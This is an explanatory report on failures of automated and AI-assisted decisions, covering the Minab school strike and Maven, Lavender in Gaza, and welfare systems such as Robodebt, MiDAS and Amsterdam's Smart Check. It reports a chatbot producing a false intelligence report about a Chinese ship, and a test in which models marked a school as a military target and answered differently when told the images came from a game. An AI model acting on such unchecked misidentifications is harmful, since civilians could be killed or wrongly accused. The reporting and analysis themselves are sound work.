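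Before a strike, a target passes through a series of steps the military calls the *kill chain*. The fullest account of how this worked in Iran is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), for which Bloomberg reporters interviewed officials involved in the inquiry. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders traditionally take part before a crew launches a weapon. Maven now sits between the incoming intelligence and the later reviews. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, said people kept final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express.

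Staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. This could have left more time to check each target, but the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Reported death tolls differ. Bloomberg reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Amnesty International's count of 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, 168 of them children. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites the figure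 of at least 175 that Iranian authorities gave the New York Times. It also matched some names on lists of the dead with names on body bags and coffins.

The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images show the school and the base inside one compound in 2013, and a fence between them by 2016. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The Pentagon's target database still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

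An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes to the building as early as 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the target database. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The target database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019, but nobody corrected its entry.

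Reports disagree about how old the planners' information was. The New York Times said the imagery was seven years old. Images from 2019 should already have shown the fence and the playground, so if that figure is right, somebody had usable pictures and either did not study them or trusted the written classification. CNN's sources said much of the intelligence behind the opening targets, including data on the IRGC site beside the school, was more than ten years old (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Pictures that old might have shown no boundary.

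### The warnings and the missing checks

The Pentagon's software for developing targets marked some records as out of date. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes despite these warnings. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

The analyst's note described what had changed at the site, but the warnings covered only the age of a record. A commander who saw one would have known that the information was old but not that the building was a school. Analysts had been updating the records before the war but had not finished. They began with mobile and more threatening targets and left fixed sites until last. That order makes sense for finding missile launchers, which move, but the use of a fixed building can also change.

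A warning that a record is old also does little to identify mistakes if most of the records are old. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets carry the warning, and three of those 600 are civilian sites. A commander who dropped all 600 would give up most of the attack to avoid three mistakes, which may be partly why someone in a hurry would ignore the warnings. It would be better to recheck the 600 targets. At half an hour each, that would take 300 hours, or six hours for a team of 50 analysts. These numbers are invented, but on this estimate, rechecking probably depended more on staff and priorities than on whether a few days was enough time.

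The military may not have had enough of those analysts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, the Pentagon's early AI programme, said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. American doctrine includes an optional step for this, called *target vetting*. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Centcom vetted its targets.

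The Pentagon had also cut the staff who look for civilians near a target. The Biden administration expanded this work, known as *civilian harm mitigation*, after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. The teams map the civilian surroundings of a target and propose ways to attack it with less danger to civilians. About 200 people once worked on the programme, according to ProPublica figures cited by Straight Arrow News. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then dismantled most of the programme. Officials told Bloomberg that this cut the teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and reduced Centcom's team from ten to one. ProPublica reported that Centcom later refilled a few posts.

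No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. The rules did not require such a review, but it had become routine. Officials attributed its absence to the cuts and to a decision to leave the teams out of planning. It is uncertain whether the teams would have noticed the school, but they would have had reason to check who was using the buildings, which the other reviewers did not do.

Confidence in the military classification stayed high as the target moved from one review to the next. Extra reviewers catch few additional mistakes when they share a source of error, as when a doctor and a model misread the same scans. If every reviewer looked up the same database entry, reading it more carefully would not have revealed that it was wrong.

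### How much did Maven contribute?

Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for detecting faulty intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that staff who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says.

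If staff skipped a check because Maven had not flagged a problem, they made an omission error, even if Maven worked exactly as Palantir had promised. But if commanders saw warnings and went ahead, as in CNN's account, a missing flag did not mislead them. Both accounts could be true if the staff who prepared the list in Maven saw no warning, while commanders above them knew in general that many records were old. Nobody has said publicly which of them saw warnings.

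Semafor's sources blamed human analysts instead of AI. Much of the evidence fits this account, because people had left the entry uncorrected for years before Maven was involved. But it does not rule out over-reliance on AI, which is also a human failing. An organisation can encourage over-reliance by introducing a system quickly and not explaining what it does not check.

Reports also conflict on whether Maven proposed the school as a target. Bloomberg's sources said the site was already classified as an IRGC facility when it entered Maven with other potential targets, and that it emerged as one of those recommended for the first day. The Decoder reported that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, and The Washington Post reported that Maven generated and ranked targets. None of these reports establishes that a model picked the school. If Maven only stored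 the entry, it contributed little more than a spreadsheet would have, but if it moved the school up the list, its ranking may have made the old misclassification look like a new recommendation.

The Pentagon's inquiry could settle some of this. It opened in March, after a preliminary assessment found the US at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). In July, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) reported that an officer from outside Centcom had submitted an initial version in April and that Centcom had held on to it. The Pentagon had also not ordered the last stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One US official said the inquiry was meant to replace this stage and was taking longer because the failures went back years. Only a handful of officers could read the interviews with those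 involved, though commanders still launching strikes might have learned from them.

In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, the Hindustan Times reports. The mission concluded that the US had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, which the laws of war require of an attacker. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a White House spokeswoman dismissed the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes.

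### Could software have caught the mistake?

Some targeting experts think more automation would have helped. A program could compare each entry in the target database with a public source such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. It would only need to detect that one source described a military facility and another a school, which doesn't require understanding the picture. If it had also searched the analyst's tool, it might have found the 2019 note.

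In the invented example of 600 old records, such a comparison could cut the number of sites a commander looks at first from 600 to 20 or 30. It would miss civilian buildings that no map shows, and somebody would still have to remove the target. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many it had missed or how many of its flags were wrong.

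In November 2026, Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, published a test of 14 models from eight companies. Researchers gave the models public satellite images of the area around the Minab school, taken in 2024 and 2025. By then, a wall had separated the school from the base for years. The researchers asked the models to mark military targets with coordinates or boxes, and sometimes limited them to three targets. They counted the school as marked if a box covered it or a point fell inside its outline, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*.

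| Model | Marked the school when told the images were real | Marked the school when told they came from a game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 of 32 trials | 23 of 32 trials |
| Three OpenAI models | 0 of 32 each | 9, 11 and 13 of 32 |

These results do not show what caused the strike. Opus 5.5 did not exist at the time; Reuters reported its launch on 22 September 2026, nearly seven months after the strike. The test left out military doctrine, legal review and human oversight, and Vals could not test the government versions of models that the Pentagon uses, as Mehr News' *نقش هوش مصنوعی در هدف قرار دادن مدرسه میناب* notes, citing Bloomberg. The models also had to interpret a picture, whereas Centcom's planners started from a database entry that already contained the wrong answer. When the results appeared, the Pentagon was still describing its inquiry as ongoing, according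 to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*.

The test is more useful as a warning about using general-purpose models to review targets. Opus 5.5 had recent images that showed the wall, and it still marked the school in about two-thirds of trials. The OpenAI models never did so when told the images were real, but all three sometimes did when told they came from a game. The buildings had not changed, so the wording of the request must have affected the result. But all the trials concerned one school, so the percentages are not error rates for schools in general. Vals also asked the models to find targets. A model asked to look for reasons not to strike might do better, and this would be easy to test.

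Anthropic said its rules prohibited the uses Vals simulated, and that the test measured image recognition, not performance in real military operations, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. It also said current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI also prohibits such uses of its public models. Both companies said they were developing further safeguards.

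### A false report about a Chinese ship

During the same war as the Minab case, in which the wrong information was years old, the US military nearly acted on false information that an American analyst had just produced with AI. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, describes the episode. That spring, a report circulated through the military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

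The analyst, who worked for a special operations command, had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*.

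Four sources told CNN that the military then prepared to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called it off, according to BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs*.

One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is an untestable judgement about what China would have done if Americans had boarded the ship. CNN could not learn what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that it's unclear whether the analyst knew about the mistake, or what checks the report went through before it reached the people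 planning the operation. The Pentagon did not comment.

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Officers are used to trusting standard intelligence reports, as Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* notes. They do so partly because writing one normally requires an analyst to sort through the evidence. People make a similar assumption about precise citations, which made the invented court decisions in *Mata v. Avianca* more believable. A chatbot can produce the format without the analysis behind it, and later readers can't tell from the text whether anyone did that analysis. Still, an analyst who believed the chatbot could have typed the report by hand, and it might have spread just as fast.

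The late check on the ship succeeded because officials went back to the intelligence instead of rereading the report. In Minab, by contrast, the reviewers seem to have kept returning to the same database entry. The reports on the ship do not explain what made officials look when they did. A normal procedure may have worked, though alarmingly late, or somebody may just have happened to have doubts, in which case the military was lucky.

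One of CNN's sources said such mistakes were not isolated in the intelligence agencies. Some older officials thought AI had put pressure on analysts to write and distribute reports faster, and several sources said younger analysts trusted the tools too readily. These are impressions, and nobody has published a count of false reports or compared how often older and younger analysts write them.

The Pentagon wants staff to use these tools more. In January 2026 Hegseth announced an Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy to put leading American models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel", and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to experiments. More than 1.3 million people have since used the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, entering tens of millions of prompts in five months. Even if only one prompt in a million led to a serious false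 report, there would have been dozens of such reports.

Officials defend the speed by arguing that the US must not fall behind China or another opponent that makes decisions faster. That concern is reasonable, but speed is useful only if the decision is right. Officials familiar with the programmes told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different rules, with no common standard for verifying their output. There is no evidence that the January strategy caused the false report, but removing barriers before agreeing on how to check the output makes another false report more likely.

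### Lavender's 20 seconds

A check can also fail because it tests for the wrong thing. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system the Israeli military had used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it scored residents by how closely their data resembled those of known militants. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

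According to these officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand early in the war and found Lavender about 90% accurate. The army then allowed much wider use of Lavender's lists. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

At an error rate of 10%, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have had little or no connection to a militant group. That is not an estimate of how many people Israel wrongly killed, since the military did not attack everyone on the list and the sample may not have represented all of it. At 20 seconds each, officers would need about 206 hours to approve the whole list. The larger problem is that they checked the person's sex, which would catch a woman the system had marked by mistake but not a civilian man, so giving them ten minutes for the same check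 would have made little difference.

The 90% figure is also open to doubt, because it depends on who counts as a militant. One source said the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run security ministry whom he did not consider militants. If the people who checked the sample used an equally broad definition, they would have counted such employees as correctly identified.

The Israeli military disputes all of this. It denies using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and calls Lavender a database that lets analysts cross-reference intelligence. It says analysts must independently examine each target and confirm that it meets the requirements of international law and Israeli directives. Here the military is describing its rules, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did, so both could be accurate. The officers had first-hand knowledge,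 and several gave similar accounts. But they were anonymous, and no outsider has inspected the system or its records.

Lavender's errors would be harder to catch than the one in Minab, where anyone with a recent satellite photograph could have seen a playground. A photograph doesn't show whether someone belongs to an armed group. To judge that, an officer would need to examine calls, contacts or informants' reports, and an officer without time to do so has only the system's conclusion.

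### Lindsay's argument about war and institutions

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who studies military technology, offered a general explanation for such problems in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). He argues that AI works well in business because stable institutions support it. Companies have shared standards, plenty of consistent data and broad agreement about what counts as success. War tends to lack these conditions. Opponents hide, deceive and break rules, and commanders may disagree about their goals. Lindsay therefore expects AI to be most useful in military work that resembles ordinary administration. He also expects it to make armed forces more complicated and so create more work for people.

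Lavender fits this argument well because militants have good reason to hide, and the officers' accounts suggest that people within the military disagreed about who counted as a militant. A model can't resolve that disagreement, and its scores can make it harder to notice.

The Minab strike supports Lindsay's claim that AI depends on institutions, but it gives little support to the claim that war itself removes the conditions AI needs. Keeping a list of buildings up to date is ordinary administration, and the US had almost ten years before the war to correct the school's entry. The school operated openly, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Iran disguised it. The US lacked a connection between two databases and somebody responsible for correcting the entry, and the war then added time pressure. This is somewhat encouraging, since a government can fix its own records more easily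 than it can make an enemy predictable.

There is little evidence that military AI spares civilians by providing better information, as its supporters often hope. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American experiments with AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after the US introduced AI, but that alone doesn't show that AI was responsible, because the number and type of strikes also affect how many civilians die.

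Ukraine's air defence may be a better example of what AI can do in war. Defence24 credits Maven with helping Ukraine stop most of Russia's attack drones despite shortages of air-defence equipment, though it gives no figures. If that is right, such systems can work in war. Drones arrive in large numbers and resemble one another, and crews soon learn whether they have hit one. These conditions are close to those Lindsay thinks AI needs. A target database provides no similar feedback, and the entry for the school in Minab stayed wrong for about ten years.

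## What happens when automated decisions enter welfare administration?

When a welfare agency accuses people of owing money, they can write back. Agencies rely on these replies because their own records are incomplete and the claimant can often fill the gaps. In Australia and Michigan, agencies automated the accusation and treated a missing reply as proof. Dutch officials reclaimed a whole year's benefit from parents who could not document every detail. Each agency had shifted the *burden of proof*, the duty to produce the evidence, from itself to the claimant. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer system, ran it on live applications and then abandoned it.

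### How averaging produced false debts in Australia

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit falls as that fortnight's earnings rise. The Department of Human Services also received annual earnings figures from the tax office. When these didn't match the person's reports, a compliance officer used to check the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officers did this for about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment. From 2015 the government replaced most of this work with a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

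A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to its overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the software spread a person's earnings evenly over the period the employer had given if the person did not explain a discrepancy or agreed that the annual figure was right. That period was often the whole financial year, even for people who had worked for only part of it.

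Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights, loses her job, and lives on benefits for the next 13. To keep the sums simple, assume that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, that the first $100 of earnings does not affect it, and that each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. (These rates are invented.)

| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each of the first 13 fortnights | $2,000 | $1,000 |
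| Earnings in each of the next 13 fortnights | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due in each of the next 13 fortnights | $500 | $50 |
| Total benefit due | $6,500 | $650 |

She received $6,500, so the software finds a debt of 13 × ($500 − $50) = $5,850. The department also charged a 10% penalty, which would raise the debt to $6,435. But she owes nothing. The software uses the right annual earnings and divides them correctly, but the law based her entitlement on what she actually earned in each fortnight. Averaging works for somebody with a steady wage but is unreliable for people who move in and out of work, many of whom need benefits for that reason.

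The Commission described the software as a system of business rules that could not depart from defined actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The software had not learned its method from data.

### Silence as evidence

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. Its letters went to addresses and online accounts that many former recipients no longer used. Others logged on and confirmed the annual figure, as the letter instructed, without any warning that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online phase.

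Failing to answer a letter is evidence of a debt only if people who owe money are less likely to reply than people who don't. Nothing suggests that the department tested this. Someone who had moved would miss the letter whether or not they owed anything.

People who tried to prove their earnings might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want a former boss to know they had claimed benefits. Compliance officers had previously used legal powers to get this information from employers, but under Robodebt the department left that work to the people themselves, who had no such powers.

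It also left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to push recipients online, and told staff to direct callers online too. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that in the online phase there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

The expected savings depended on removing those people. The government planned 866,857 reviews, which would have taken about 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 a year. After September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. It hoped the reviews would save $1.1 billion, or roughly $1,270 each, so it could not afford to have officers spend long on each one. The plan also assumed that the unexamined files would yield as much money as the examined ones. The Commission thought this unlikely, because officers had already reviewed the largest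 discrepancies and had probably recovered most of the overpaid money.

### Legal advice, compensation and blame

In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and said, falsely, that the method of assessing income would not change. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the department draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but officials never asked for a final version. The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not establish a debt.

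The government then refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion. It settled a class action in 2020 for $112 million, but the claimants' lawyers later reopened the case using evidence from the Royal Commission. In June 2026 a federal judge approved a further settlement that included $475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800. The scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), whereas the budget package that contained it was supposed to save $1.7 billion. The company that funded the lawsuit is appealing over its own share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

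Nobody faces prosecution as a result of the anti-corruption inquiry. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers who were preparing the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that key admissions are inadmissible in a criminal trial and that the remaining evidence was too weak to refer either case to prosecutors.

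The law has changed more slowly. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Australia still had no such framework in November 2026, when the Centre for Public Integrity, a research group, warned that the government risked repeating Robodebt. It cited a tool that sets home-care support for older people. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) reports that the tool often underestimates what people need and that assessors are not allowed to correct its results, whereas the Polish job-centre clerks could change a profile, though they almost never did.

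### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch affair involved machine learning, but only in one part of the process. The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks entitlement afterwards. It used a risk classification model, which scored applications by their risk of inaccuracy, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). An application could be inaccurate because it was fraudulent or because it was missing a signature. The model was self-learning and used a few dozen indicators, including whether a parent had a second nationality, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

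A civil servant then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International found that these officials were not told why the model had given a high score. They could examine the file, but they did not know which part of it had raised the score or whether that was a good reason for suspicion. A score without an explanation also makes selective adherence more likely, because an official who already distrusts a group has nothing specific to check that distrust against.

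The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that the tax authority was up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks as other parents, NL Times reports. Secret blacklists made this worse because a listing raised a parent's risk score, and officials recorded unsubstantiated signs of fraud as well as credible ones. Parents could not find out why they were on a list or defend themselves, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million and called its use of dual nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

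Families lost money because of how the authority treated whatever the check turned up, not because of the flag itself. If a family received €10,000 in a year and could not prove that it had paid the last €300 of its own share of the childcare fees, the authority would reclaim the full €10,000 instead of an amount proportional to the gap. The country's highest court for such disputes accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so appeals on that point usually failed.

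The model therefore influenced which families were checked, and the recovery rule determined how much they had to repay for a small mistake. Selecting families at random would have spread the harm more evenly, but the authority would still have demanded €10,000 over a €300 mistake. In one of the cases that first exposed the affair, officials stopped payments to more than 200 families without using a model, because they suspected the families' childminding agency.

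Dutch officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary report blamed the government, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went further than Robodebt and accused people of fraud. Michigan's unemployment agency introduced it in October 2013. The state wanted to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to a University of Michigan explainer (2024).

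MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported. If the records disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. It could issue a fraud finding if no answer arrived in time. Fraud requires intent, which neither a discrepancy nor an unanswered questionnaire shows. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount.

Bridge Michigan reports that by February 2017 the agency had taken more than $14,000 from the pay of a worker named Jason Doss and said he still owed nearly $70,000, of which over $62,000 was penalties. He was among many workers who said the agency had never told them precisely what they had done wrong.

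The reported error rates for MiDAS measure different things. The most quoted, 93%, comes from an initial state review of more than 20,000 findings. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) explains that another figure, 92%, comes from the state auditor, who found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. Appealed cases are not typical, so the 92% figure could overstate the problem.

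The agency finished a full review in August 2017. It covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). The agency grouped the cases by who had decided them.

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

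The agency reversed about 70% of its findings across both groups. The lower reversal rate in the second row suggests that staff helped, though they may also have handled clearer cases. Even so, in nearly half of the cases where an employee had some part in the accusation, the agency could not show fraud.

Appeals caught few of these errors early because the agency had not given people proper notice and many missed the deadline. The agency eventually refunded $20.8 million. In 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action over seizing wages and tax refunds without due process, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan reports that about 3,200 people share that money, although the state has acknowledged that MiDAS accused about 40,000. One reason is that the settlement covers only people whose assets the state seized on or after 9 March 2015,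 according to the AI Incident Database.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam started work on Smart Check when the childcare affair was still a recent memory. The system scored new applications for social assistance, so it could prompt an investigation before the city had paid anything. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city said the model used 15 data points and had learned from historical data, and that an employee would check each application it flagged. The city also tested for bias by age, country of birth and nationality, and listed equal treatment among the advantages of its approach.

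It chose a type of model called an *explainable boosting machine*. Such a model works out a separate contribution for each factor and adds them together:

risk score = contribution of factor 1 + contribution of factor 2 + … + contribution of factor 15.

An employee can therefore see which factors raised a score, which the Dutch tax officials could not. (Some versions also add contributions from pairs of factors.)

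The early model still produced biased results. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentary by a technology speaker, says it unfairly targeted migrants and men. Developers responded by *reweighting* the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Reweighting can help if earlier investigators had looked harder at one group and so found more errors there. The labels in such records are a proxy for actual errors, because they include only the errors that somebody found.

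In the live pilot, the model instead unfairly targeted Dutch nationals and women, according to the same commentary. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the algorithm and data on real applicants for an investigation published in 2025. A project summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund confirms the bias against women and says that the remaining biases led the city to scrap the system. According to the version of the article republished by the Pulitzer Center, officials concluded that Smart Check was still not "fair and effective".

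A reweighted model can go wrong in this way because developers choose the weights using old cases. If new applicants differ from the old ones, the correction may be too strong for one group and too weak for another. A short pilot also contains few cases from some groups, so part of the change could be due to chance.

The city also faced a problem that better data would not fix. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 applicants, and 10% of applications in the first group and 20% in the second need investigation. In both groups, suppose a model correctly flags 60% of the applications that need investigation and wrongly flags 20% of the rest.

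| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that need investigation | 100 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 60 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 180 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are right | 25% | 43% |

An applicant who has done nothing wrong has the same 20% risk of being flagged in either group, which seems fair, but a flag is much more likely to be wrong for someone in Group A. The city could adjust the model to make flags equally reliable, but applicants in the two groups would then face unequal risks of a false flag or a missed error. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and engineers should not make that decision alone.

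### What caused the harm

| | Robodebt | Dutch affair | MiDAS | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role of machine learning | None | Selected some families for checks | Apparently none in the fraud findings | Selected applications for investigation |
| Harmful rule | Averaged earnings proved a debt | Small errors cost the whole benefit | Discrepancy or silence proved fraud | None comparable |
| Incentive to recover money | Budget savings | Political pressure to fight fraud | Revenue and large penalties | Weaker, since checks came before payment |
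| Route of appeal | Tribunal could cancel individual debts, but the method continued | Courts upheld full recovery until 2019 | Poor notice and missed deadlines | An employee checked each flag before any decision |

Machine learning was essential to Smart Check, the system that did the least harm. It was significant but not necessary in the Dutch affair, and Robodebt did not use it. Its role in MiDAS is less certain because Michigan has not published the system's full workings, but the known faults came from written rules.

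Software still mattered, because it let the Australian department apply an unlawful rule by sending 20,000 notices a week, which it could not have done if officers had prepared each one. A learned model could similarly let an agency apply a harsh recovery policy to far more people than manual work would allow.

### The case for automated checks

Caseworkers also make inconsistent decisions when no algorithm advises them. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (2013), by Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand, studied American disability claims and found that some examiners approved claims more often than others. It estimated that for 23% of applicants, the outcome depended on which examiner they got. This doesn't show which examiners were right, but two people with the same claim should get the same decision regardless of who handles it.

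Software applies the same rule to every case. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the Royal Commission's view that automated systems can improve consistency, accuracy and transparency when an agency uses them well. But consistency is only valuable if the rule is sound, and Robodebt consistently applied an unsound rule to people with uneven earnings.

Too little checking is also expensive. According to Bridge Michigan, the state's unemployment agency paid billions of dollars to actual fraudsters during the COVID-19 pandemic. Stopping them would have been even harder if the agency had abandoned automated matching altogether because of MiDAS.

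Some of Robodebt's critics accepted automated matching too. Economic Justice Australia, a group of welfare-rights centres, told a Senate committee that data matching should only be a starting point for investigation by compliance officers, according to a reprint of the committee's report by barnoldlaw (2022). This is close to what Australia did before 2015, when software found discrepancies and officers established whether there was a debt.

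More detailed data can also remove the need to guess. Since December 2020, the Australian government has been able to show many benefit recipients the earnings their employers report each payday. Recipients can confirm or correct the figure while they still have the payslip, and no one has to estimate a fortnight's income from an annual total.

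## Why do institutions fail to notice and correct the errors?

A few old payslips could show that a Robodebt calculation was wrong, yet the Australian government went on raising debts based on averaged income for more than four years. An error can last that long without anybody hiding it. Sometimes the institution never sees the outcome that would expose a bad decision, or it gets used to small failures that have done no harm so far. After a serious failure, it may punish the nearest operator and change nothing else. People who rely on a system may also lose the skill they need to check it.

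### Outcomes that nobody sees

Courts learn whether defendants they release before trial return to court, but not whether those they detain would have. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty, in which past decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that bail decisions therefore hide some of the outcomes that courts want risk scores to predict.

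Suppose a score rates 200 defendants as high-risk. Judges detain 150 and release 50, and 10 of the 50 fail to return to court. The recorded failure rate is 20%, but the rate for all 200 depends on how the other 150 would have behaved if released.

| Share of the 150 detained who would have failed to return | Failures among all 200 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5% |
| 20%, the same as those released | 40 | 20% |
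| 60% | 100 | 50% |
| All | 160 | 80% |

Every row is consistent with the court's records. The second row would be a good guess if judges had picked the 50 at random, but they probably released the defendants who seemed most reliable, perhaps because a relative promised to bring them back. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such private information leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. A model trained on the 50 could rate similar defendants as fairly safe, and a court that followed it might release many who are not safe.

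The court also learns about only one kind of mistake. If it releases someone who commits a crime, the victim will notice and newspapers may report it. If it detains someone who would have returned to court, nothing happens to reveal the mistake. Officials who respond to the errors they can see will tend to make the system stricter.

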